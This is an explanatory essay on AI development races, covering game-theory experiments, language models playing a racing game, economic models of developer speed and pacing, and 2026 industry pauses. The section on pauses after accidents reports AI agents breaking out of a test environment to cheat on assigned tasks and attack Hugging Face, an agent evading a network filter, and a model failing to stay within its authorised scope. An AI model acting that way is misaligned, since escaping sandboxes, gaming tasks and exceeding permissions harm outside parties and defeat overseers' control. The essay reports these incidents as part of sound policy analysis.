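Suppose a law made the players pay for the outsiders' loss, at 50 points per setback, and they had other money to pay with. At 10 percent risk, two unsafe players would then expect 56.2 points each, less than the 59 they would get from mutual safety. But an unsafe player facing a safe one would still expect more than 104. The law would turn Deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma. The race would continue, but both players would have a reason to want a common rule.

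### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. After every round, they could see both players' positions, earnings and accumulated risk. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, the same as the fixed fee for taking part.

Two predictions that the researchers had registered before collecting data both failed. People did not play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. Their taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by letting them choose among six gambles, also did not predict how they played.

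This behavior is very different from what theory predicts for players who reliably copy whatever paid best, which is that they would be unsafe nearly all the time at 60 percent risk and almost never at 90. A winner at 90 percent risk who was unsafe in 56 percent of rounds had about an even chance of losing everything. The theoretical model fits the data best when imitation is only weakly related to payoffs and random changes of strategy are common, so the fit is poor evidence that participants were weighing the incentives.

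After seeing these results, the researchers added a treatment with a maximum risk of 10 percent, where participants were unsafe 64 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between this group and either of the others about one time in twenty. The groups also played months apart, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the risk level is no longer distinguishable from chance.

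The remaining findings come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns they had not committed to testing. The clearest is that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had. If a participant had just played safe and the race was nearly level, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the participant would play unsafe next by about 80 percent. But when the analysis accounts for some pairs being more inclined to play unsafe than others, the estimate falls to about 30 percent and becomes hard to distinguish from chance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to play unsafe anyway.

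The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis omits the participant's first-round choice. The relation reversed after a round in which only the participant chose unsafely, when people who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. A simpler analysis that ignores these distinctions shows no tendency for those behind to take more risks. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because unsafe moves put a player ahead. Players who were behind did have a good reason to gamble, though, because a setback could harm them only if they caught up.

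Every participant played against a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher earnings that unsafe play brought in each round.

### How language models played

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share for humans was 56 percent. The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round, and each model figure comes from only ten races.

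| Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. GPT-5.4-nano's averages are close to the human ones, but its individual moves followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a human's next move but was almost no help in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

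Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice almost every time at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. It was unsafe in 33 percent of its decisions overall, which suggests that it was mostly safe at 60 percent too. Two identical players who can count on making the same choice would do best by following this pattern, since they get a higher payoff if both are unsafe at 10 percent risk and if both are safe at 60 and 90 percent. The pattern alone doesn't show that the model chose for this reason.

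Pham and colleagues have good reason to be cautious. They tested how well a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. It also played differently when the researchers used a different story to describe the same game. They didn't report such a test for the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear how many of those understood the game.

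Instructions about character had a much larger effect than most changes to the game itself. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played. A simulated race between language models may therefore mainly reflect what its designers wrote in the prompt.

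The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Without a character description, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it was unsafe more often when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because the most reckless copies had already moved to the front.

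Adding players also lowers the stakes for each of them. The market in each round is still worth 4 points and the prize 100, so *n* players who are always unsafe expect 136/*n* points each before allowing for setbacks. Each player still gives up 9 points over the race by being safe. The players therefore do better with mutual safety only when the maximum risk is above 9*n*/136, which is 20 percent with three players, 26 with four and 33 with five. Because each player has less to lose in a larger group, the players will all accept a higher risk. At a maximum risk of 30 percent, four players would be in a dilemma and five would not, though outsiders would be no better off with five.

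### From a game to a company

These games are most useful for showing what we would need to know about real companies to tell whether they face a dilemma. If delay costs the companies nothing, they face one when rushing raises their risk of losing what they have at stake by more than the cost of being careful, measured as a share of that stake. For example, if thorough testing would cost each of two companies 3 percent of its expected winnings, both would gain from a rule requiring them to test if skipping the tests added more than 3 percentage points to that risk. If the prize also shrinks while they wait, because customers lose interest or a third company arrives, the threshold is higher.

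Participants in the experiment could see their risk on the screen, but companies have to estimate theirs and may reach different figures. In the experimental game, a company that put the maximum risk at 10 percent would see no reason for a pact, while a rival that put it at 20 percent would see an urgent reason for one, even if both were honest and neither was unusually greedy.

The participants' behaviour is harder to apply to companies. They were anonymous strangers who played for a few pounds and had at most two minutes for each decision. A company's directors can take months, hire people to do the calculations and talk to their rivals. They also have reputations to protect and laws to obey. They might respond to a rise in risk from 60 to 90 percent, although the participants did not. They might also copy a rival's haste for reasons the game leaves out, such as pressure from investors.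 Fernández Domingos and Han list many of these differences and note that their game includes only private risk, although many real failures harm other people. The three studies also share an author and a basic design, so their agreement on how to describe a race isn't independent evidence that companies are in one.

The 2020 journal version of *To Regulate or Not* opens by warning that the consequences of believing in a race can make it real, even if there was none before. In the stag hunt at 60 percent risk, two players who would both prefer to be safe will both be unsafe if each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will be safe. Telling them they are in a race could be enough to lower their estimates that far.

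## How much of the haste comes from the contest, and how much from shared risk?

A developer may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals and because it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University models both reasons together and works out how fast developers would go if either were missing.

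### What each developer chooses and stands to lose

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research, which makes its models stronger. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. If developers use half their computing power for research, which Gan calls full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

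Research speed rises only with the square root of the compute spent on it. Each developer's total compute also doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages. A developer that spends a share *x* on research therefore finishes after

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*))

months. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent adds only about four months.

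The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI. The monthly hazard comes from AI systems for as long as they are in use, and from training stronger ones, however slowly the developer goes. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been.

The hazard summed over the whole period is *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the chance is 75 percent. If every developer took one more month, extra safety knowledge would lower *H* by about 0.11, while longer exposure to dangerous models would raise it by about 0.03. The net reduction is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month in Gan's units, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

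Three developers each account for a third of the total hazard. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each has a company worth *B*, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3*B*. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later model. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of both rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

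Each developer maximises

chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (*B* + 3*B* × chance of winning),

where the discount, *r*, is 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year.

### Three hurdles for one more month of delay

Gan uses the term *hurdle* for the smallest reduction in hazard that makes another month of delay worthwhile. The higher a developer's hurdle, the less willing the developer is to wait.

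Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so they get the entire reduction in hazard. Each loses 0.25 percent of its payoff to discounting, and nobody's chance of winning changes. The hurdle is therefore *r*, or 0.25 percent a month.

Now suppose the developers choose separately, but a lottery awards the prize, so arriving early doesn't help to win it. A developer that waits a month alone still loses 0.25 percent, but it reduces only its own third of the hazard, so the saving has to be three times as large to make up for the loss. With *N* developers, the threshold is *Nr*, which is 0.75 percent here.

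In the race, a developer that waits alone also falls behind. With three level developers, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 3*B*, that is a loss of 0.05*B*. The developer's expected stake is *B* plus a third of 3*B*, or 2*B*, so it loses 2.5 percent of its stake. Discounting brings the cost of the month to 2.75 percent. Since the developer again gets only a third of the saving in hazard, the hurdle is 8.25 percent. The general formula is

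*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* is the contest's sensitivity to a head start, 0.075 per month, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers could own at the end, here 3*B* out of 6*B*, or one half.

Developers slow down until the saving from another month has shrunk to their hurdle. The table shows where they stop.

| | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
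|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

These developers do have a collective action problem. The next table uses Gan's values to compare following the common rule with racing at full speed. It shows one developer's expected payoff in multiples of *B*.

| | Both rivals keep to the rule | One rival races | Both rivals race |
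|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the rule | 1.59 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Race | 2.24 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

Racing is better in every column, but if all three race, each gets less than a third of what it would get if all kept to the rule. With only these two choices, the game is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to keep to the rule wouldn't hold without enforcement.

### Why the contest's share depends on the order

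Gan measures how much each force contributes by removing them one at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. A common rule would lower it from 75 to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for 63 of those 69 percentage points, or 91 percent.

In the other order, each developer first counts all the hazard that its own research adds, while still competing for the prize. Its hurdle is then 2.75 percent, it spends 3.1 percent of its compute on research, and the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers that chance to 6 percent. By this measure the contest accounts for 39 percent of the whole gap, and its average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

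The measures differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. The racing hurdle is 8 points higher than the common rule's. Ignoring the rivals' share of the hazard would by itself add 0.5 points, and the contest by itself would add 2.5. The other 5 points arise only when a developer both competes for the prize and ignores what its haste does to its rivals. Removing either force eliminates those 5 points, so they are attributed to whichever force is removed first.

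The average is a compromise between the two orders and doesn't predict the effect of a particular policy. The separate results are more useful for that. A policy that made the prize independent of speed would lower the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent. A policy that made each developer pay its rivals for the hazard it adds, and changed nothing else, would lower it to 33 percent.

### Changing the race without a common rule

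With two developers instead of three, each uses 11 percent of its compute for research, the takeoff period lasts 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, each uses all its compute for research except the 5 percent for safety, leaving none for customers. The takeoff period lasts less than 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. An extra developer makes each of the others responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and gives each another rival to take the prize from.

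These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share is the same however many developers there are. Gan also considers a version where each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle is then highest with three developers, at 8.25 percent, and falls to about 8 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Each developer can therefore become a little more careful as the number grows, but in Gan's examples the total danger still rises because more developers are doing dangerous work. In both versions, every new developer brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the firms.

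One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder cut to 5 percent lowers the chance to 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if all three made it.

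Rivals don't always slow down when one developer does. A very small cut in one developer's speed leaves the others' choices unchanged if the prize is 3*B*, but if the prize is smaller, a small cut makes them speed up.

Requiring more safety research makes the race less dangerous but also faster. If all three developers must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent. It would be 4 percent if the developers also followed a common rule on research. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to have the same limitation. This voluntary agreement from September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

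Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research taught developers 25 percent more, the chance of catastrophe would be 63 percent at the old speed, but the developers would speed up and raise it to 66 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress instead favours holding back. Disaster threatens there only while capabilities are ahead of safety, and firms can pause until safety catches up. In Gan's model, developers choose one speed for the whole period, so they can't use better safety research to make a pause shorter.

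Publishing all capability findings immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule. Every developer would work from the same discoveries and arrive on the same day, so research couldn't improve anyone's chance of winning. Because each developer's research would advance the whole industry, it would increase the total hazard in the same proportion as it brought the shared arrival date forward. When deciding how much research to contribute, a developer would therefore weigh the full reduction in hazard against the 0.25 percent loss from waiting, as under the common rule. On average, developers would use 0.06 percent of their compute for research.

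Gan points out that real publication falls short of this. A developer whose findings come out late has a head start until then. Developers may keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever appears. The result also depends on research having no drawbacks for the developers except time and danger. If research also reduced their income from customers, each would have a reason to leave it to the others, and together they might do less research than would be best even for themselves.

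### The common rule is best for the developers, not necessarily for the public

The common rule in this model is the developers' joint optimum, or at least their best outcome if all three choose the same constant share. Gan says this rule differs from a social optimum because it leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe.

Including everyone else could make the best speed either lower or higher. Suppose that everyone else together stands to lose nine times as much in a catastrophe as the developers do. Each month of waiting also costs them a fraction *d* of what they stand to lose, because they get the benefits later or don't live to see them. The hurdle for society is then the average of the two groups' costs of waiting, weighted by what each has at stake:

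0.1 × 0.25% + 0.9 × *d*.

The table applies this hurdle to Gan's model, with both groups' stakes measured at the end of the takeoff period. The values of *d* are invented.

| Everyone else's cost of waiting, per month | Hurdle for society | Best takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025% | longer than 69 months | below 6% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| 0.8% | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
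| 3% | 2.7% | about 37 months | 33% |
| 9.2% | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |

The developers' joint optimum is also the social optimum only if everyone else also loses 0.25 percent a month by waiting. If they lose less, even the common rule is too fast. This would be true if they were mostly future generations, who lose little when a technology arrives a few years later. If they lose more, developers who follow the common rule delay the technology too long.

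Racing at full speed is best for society only if everyone else loses about 9 percent of their stake with each month of delay. Someone who cares only about living to see the technology, and has a life expectancy of one year, loses about 8 percent a month. But in Bostrom's example, where the average person has 40 years left, people alive today lose only about 0.2 percent a month. On that basis, the race is far too fast for the public, and the developers' common rule is about right.

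Gan's own *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also shows how much depends on whether customers' interests count. It uses the same technology but considers a single developer under a regulator. The regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe, but may not reduce customers' services by more than 11.5 percent from what they would get during a full-speed takeoff, or delay any stage by more than a year. Services depend on the compute available to customers and the quality of the models.

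If customers can use the compute that research no longer needs after the takeoff period, the best constant allocation under these limits raises the safety share from 5 to about 15 percent without slowing research. All of the extra compute comes from customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early, when models are weaker and customers lose less by giving up compute, lowers the chance to 51 percent.

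Even with the limit on lost services tripled, the best constant allocation reduces research only from 50 to 48 percent, whereas the common rule for three developers stopped research almost completely. The limit on lost services rules out a long slowdown. The regulator's one-year limit on delay doesn't explain the difference, since the constant allocation delays the takeoff by less than a week.

If customers can't use the freed compute, finishing early is worth less to them, and the best allocation under the original limit does slow research, to 41 percent. If research's initial share of compute is above 64 percent, cutting it causes so little delay that it is better to take compute for safety from research than from customers, even when customers can use everything research frees. Gan chose the regulator's limits, so this calculation doesn't give the social optimum either, but it does count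 customers' losses, which the race model leaves out.

Developers might also treat some of the public's losses as their own. Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make holding back easier to sustain and leave fewer situations in which both firms always race.

### How far to trust the figures

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is an assumption from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives concrete numbers "for the sake of example". The 18-month takeoff period and the three companies come from the same example.

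Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. In this case, a common rule lowers the chance to about 4 percent. Removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap, down from 91 percent in the earlier calculation, and removing it second closes only 20 percent. The average of the two is 44 percent, so developers' disregard for the hazard they impose on one another explains more of the haste than the contest does.

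If the chance of catastrophe is below 12 percent, discounting and the shared risk are enough to explain racing at full speed, even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, which would put the model in this range. Gan argues that the right figure is higher than these medians, because the model covers only worlds where a full-speed takeoff happens. The argument is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how much higher the figure should be.

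The racing speed is also an assumption. Gan chose the contest's sensitivity to make the developers in the model use 50 percent of their compute for research, so that result is not evidence that a contest drives real companies. The 50 percent share is plausible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, uses press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and estimates that it spent $2.7 billion on running them for customers, which makes the research share about 60 percent. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though Gan notes that this includes free users and the company's own use.

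Spending a higher share on research would change the main result little. If the racing developers spent 75 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be 79 percent, and removing the contest first would close 92 percent of the gap. But developers could also choose any of these shares because they expect research to pay off regardless of what their rivals do.

The discount rate matters more. Investors in a risky industry may want a return well above 3 percent a year. At 12 percent, *r* is 1 percent a month, and the hurdle without a contest rises from 0.75 to 3 percent. The racing hurdle would still be 8.25 percent, because Gan's method fixes the speed of the race. The contest would then account for 5.25 of the 7.25 points between the racing hurdle and the common rule's. That is 72 percent of the gap, compared with 94 percent at Gan's discount rate. Some of the haste attributed to rivalry in the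 model could therefore come from investors' impatience.

If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no sensitivity to a head start makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. The median forecasts that Gan cites for the length of the takeoff range from 9 to 18 months, so this is a real possibility. If the sensitivity stays at 0.075, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff spend 95 percent on research, and removing the contest first still closes more than 90 percent of the gap.

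The case for delay depends on how much safety research achieves in a month. Gan derives this from another figure in the AI Futures Project's example, a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if the government caps the risk each company may run. But Gan treats that figure as the effect of a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

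The 69 months under a common rule are especially uncertain because they depend on compute continuing to double every six months. At that rate it grows almost 3,000-fold over the period, and by the end a research share of just 0.06 percent is more than three times what a racing developer spent on research at the start. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, which fits that doubling, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. It's much less clear that companies would keep building data centres at that pace for almost six years while their models hardly improved.

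A rule that lasted so long would also need foreign developers to stay behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. If the common rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. That is still well below the 75 percent in the race, but the gap is much smaller than with the headline figure of 6 percent.

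The same group also objects to rules that hold research to a constant share of compute, because most of the delay from such rules comes while models are still relatively weak. It would rather slow down near the end, when haste is more dangerous and stronger models could help with safety research. A shared rule that changed over time might therefore achieve more in a year than Gan's does.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all the output. The three hurdles are easy to verify by hand, but the research shares and catastrophe probabilities are harder to check because they depend on numerical calculations with an assumed hazard at each stage of the takeoff.

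## Do profit-seeking rivals restrain themselves without a rule?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms can respond when the other slows down or speeds up, unlike the developers in Gan's model. The firms care only about profit, so the model can show when self-interest alone would make them hold back.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

At any moment, each firm can race (develop at full speed), pause, or choose a speed in between. One unit of capability is the amount a firm gains in a year of racing. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI, rises by *g* units a year whatever the firms do. Since *g* is less than 1, a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold.

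There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk depends only on how far that firm is past the threshold, so the firm that is behind does not add to it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a smaller amount, β. When both firms advance by one unit, each firm's profit therefore rises by α − β.

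Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ per year, and the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both pace, they rise at the speed *g* and never meet a disaster. Their profits grow by *g*(α − β) a year. At a discount rate of *r*, each firm is then worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

times its current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow by the full α − β a year, but a disaster may end them, which has the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate. Each firm is then worth

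1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. If *g* is 0.5, α − β is 0.10 and *r* is 0.12, both firms prefer pacing when the hazard is at least 5 percent a year. The table gives each firm's value in years of current profit.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race |
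|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 25.0 | 18% |
| 4% | 14.3 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 5% | 14.3 | 14.3 | 39% |
| 8% | 14.3 | 10.0 | 55% |
| 12% | 14.3 | 7.1 | 70% |

When the annual risk of disaster is 4 percent, or about one in three over ten years, both firms still prefer racing to pacing. They face no dilemma between those two outcomes, so they have no reason to agree to pace.

Outsiders still bear the risk. Suppose they would also lose everything in a disaster, and each unit of capability makes them 2 percent better off. Replacing 0.10 with 0.02 in the formula gives them a threshold of 1 percent a year. At any annual hazard between 1 and 5 percent, the firms prefer to race even though outsiders would prefer that they pace.

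The hazard in the formula covers only disasters that destroy both firms. An accident that cost each firm a tenth of its future profits would count for a tenth as much, so such accidents would have to happen about once every two years before the firms preferred pacing. Faster safety progress lowers the threshold, because the firms give up less growth by waiting. With *g* at 0.8, it falls from 5 to 2 percent.

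When the hazard is constant, the condition does not depend on the discount rate, so patient firms are no more careful than impatient ones. If the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of safety, patient firms have more reason to choose pacing, because the most dangerous years of a race come last.

### When restraint is an equilibrium

Two firms that both prefer pacing may still race. Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm goes at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader waits for the other firm, though the leader may race a little further first. Once the firms are level, they pause until the safety threshold reaches their level, then advance as it rises.

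Firms that start too far above the threshold race even under the pacing strategy, because they would lose growth and remain exposed to the hazard during a long wait. In the example, where the hazard is 7 percent, two evenly matched firms would wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 2.3 years, so starting too late can prevent pacing.

Whether each strategy is an equilibrium depends on how much growth a firm loses by slowing down. When both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)α of yearly growth from its own slowdown but regains (1 − *g*)β because its rival has also slowed. A leader that slows alone loses the full (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.20, β is 0.10 and *g* is 0.5, each firm loses 5 percentage points of yearly growth when both slow, while a leader that slows alone loses 10.

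Below a hazard of 5 percent, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Whatever its rival did, either firm could abandon pacing and race forever, facing the same hazard as in a joint race and earning at least as much.

Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm whose rival always races does best by racing too. This is the stag hunt again, played out over time. Above 10 percent, only pacing is an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

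Fiercer competition widens the range in which firms may race even though doing so is against their own interests. If α were 0.30 and β 0.20, the lower limit would stay at 5 percent, but the upper limit would rise from 10 to 15 percent.

The results at both ends of the scale need qualifying. Fudenberg and Koh show that low hazard makes racing the *only* possible outcome if the firms also discount the future heavily. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 50 percent a year. At a hazard of 5 to 8 percent, two firms that remember each other's past conduct can do better than pacing by taking turns to develop in the dangerous zone, so the best arrangement for the firms may still endanger everyone else.

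### What rivals can see

In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep firms from starting one. Each firm paces until the other races, then races forever. The threat works quickly only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also study firms whose progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag.

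During the lag before progress becomes visible, a firm can race in secret while its rival paces. With *g* at 0.5, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead of half a unit. The rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap. In the example, with a hazard of 5.5 percent, pacing lasts only if progress becomes visible within about a year and a half. At 5.1 percent, where the firms barely prefer pacing, progress has to become visible within three and a half months. Above 10 percent, pacing can last however long the lag is.

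Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way is to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with staff-like access. Armstrong and colleagues found that close rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but each team in their model chooses only once, so nobody can punish a rival for hurrying. Knowing who is ahead can make such a one-off contest more dangerous, but when rivals compete over time, they can sustain restraint if they know who has sped up. An evaluator who confirmed that a company was keeping to an agreed pace, without disclosing how capable its models were, might reveal more about whether it had sped up than about whether it was ahead.

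The version with a lag leaves out the danger from unreleased models. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that this danger is real.

### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision, had broken out of a closed test environment to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had set them (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Council on Foreign Relations).

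OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

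For a few weeks the leading companies seemed to be holding back together. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that the frontier was "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. He added that the analogy was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Drivers slow down under a yellow flag because they expect a penalty if they don't.

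OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when an agent in training evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The pause covered training and all other work in which its most capable models used tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The commercial cost is hard to judge, but the gap was short, as OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November (the blogger thezvi, *AI #196*).

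Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made any of these pauses conditional on what the other did. The pauses aren't good evidence of mutual restraint, though, because a company without rivals would have had much the same reasons to stop if its systems had attacked strangers. The strangers could sue, and customers might not want an agent that ignores its limits. Several companies slowed down in the same weeks, but their timing adds little evidence of mutual restraint, since they had had similar accidents.

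Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after Anthropic's announcement that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a rival can't reward restraint that it couldn't predict and can't verify.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Anthropic once promised to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

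Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader's position creates danger, offers a case for this condition. In that model, a firm that slows down while level with a racing rival gives up profit without making anyone safer. But the condition also releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is when several models of racing predict the most dangerous behaviour. The condition costs the company nothing and may protect its revenue. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic made a further pledge in June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same.

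Employees made the same point about competition in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the whole field. It cited the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The statement did not bind the signatories' employers. akrolsmir (2026) counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta in a copy of the list saved on 28 July. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some thought signing could harm them.

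The companies' leaders followed on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

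The only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to the evaluators. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This supports a common rule, since a company that slows down alone loses some of its advantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should also set standards voluntarily while legislation is on its way.

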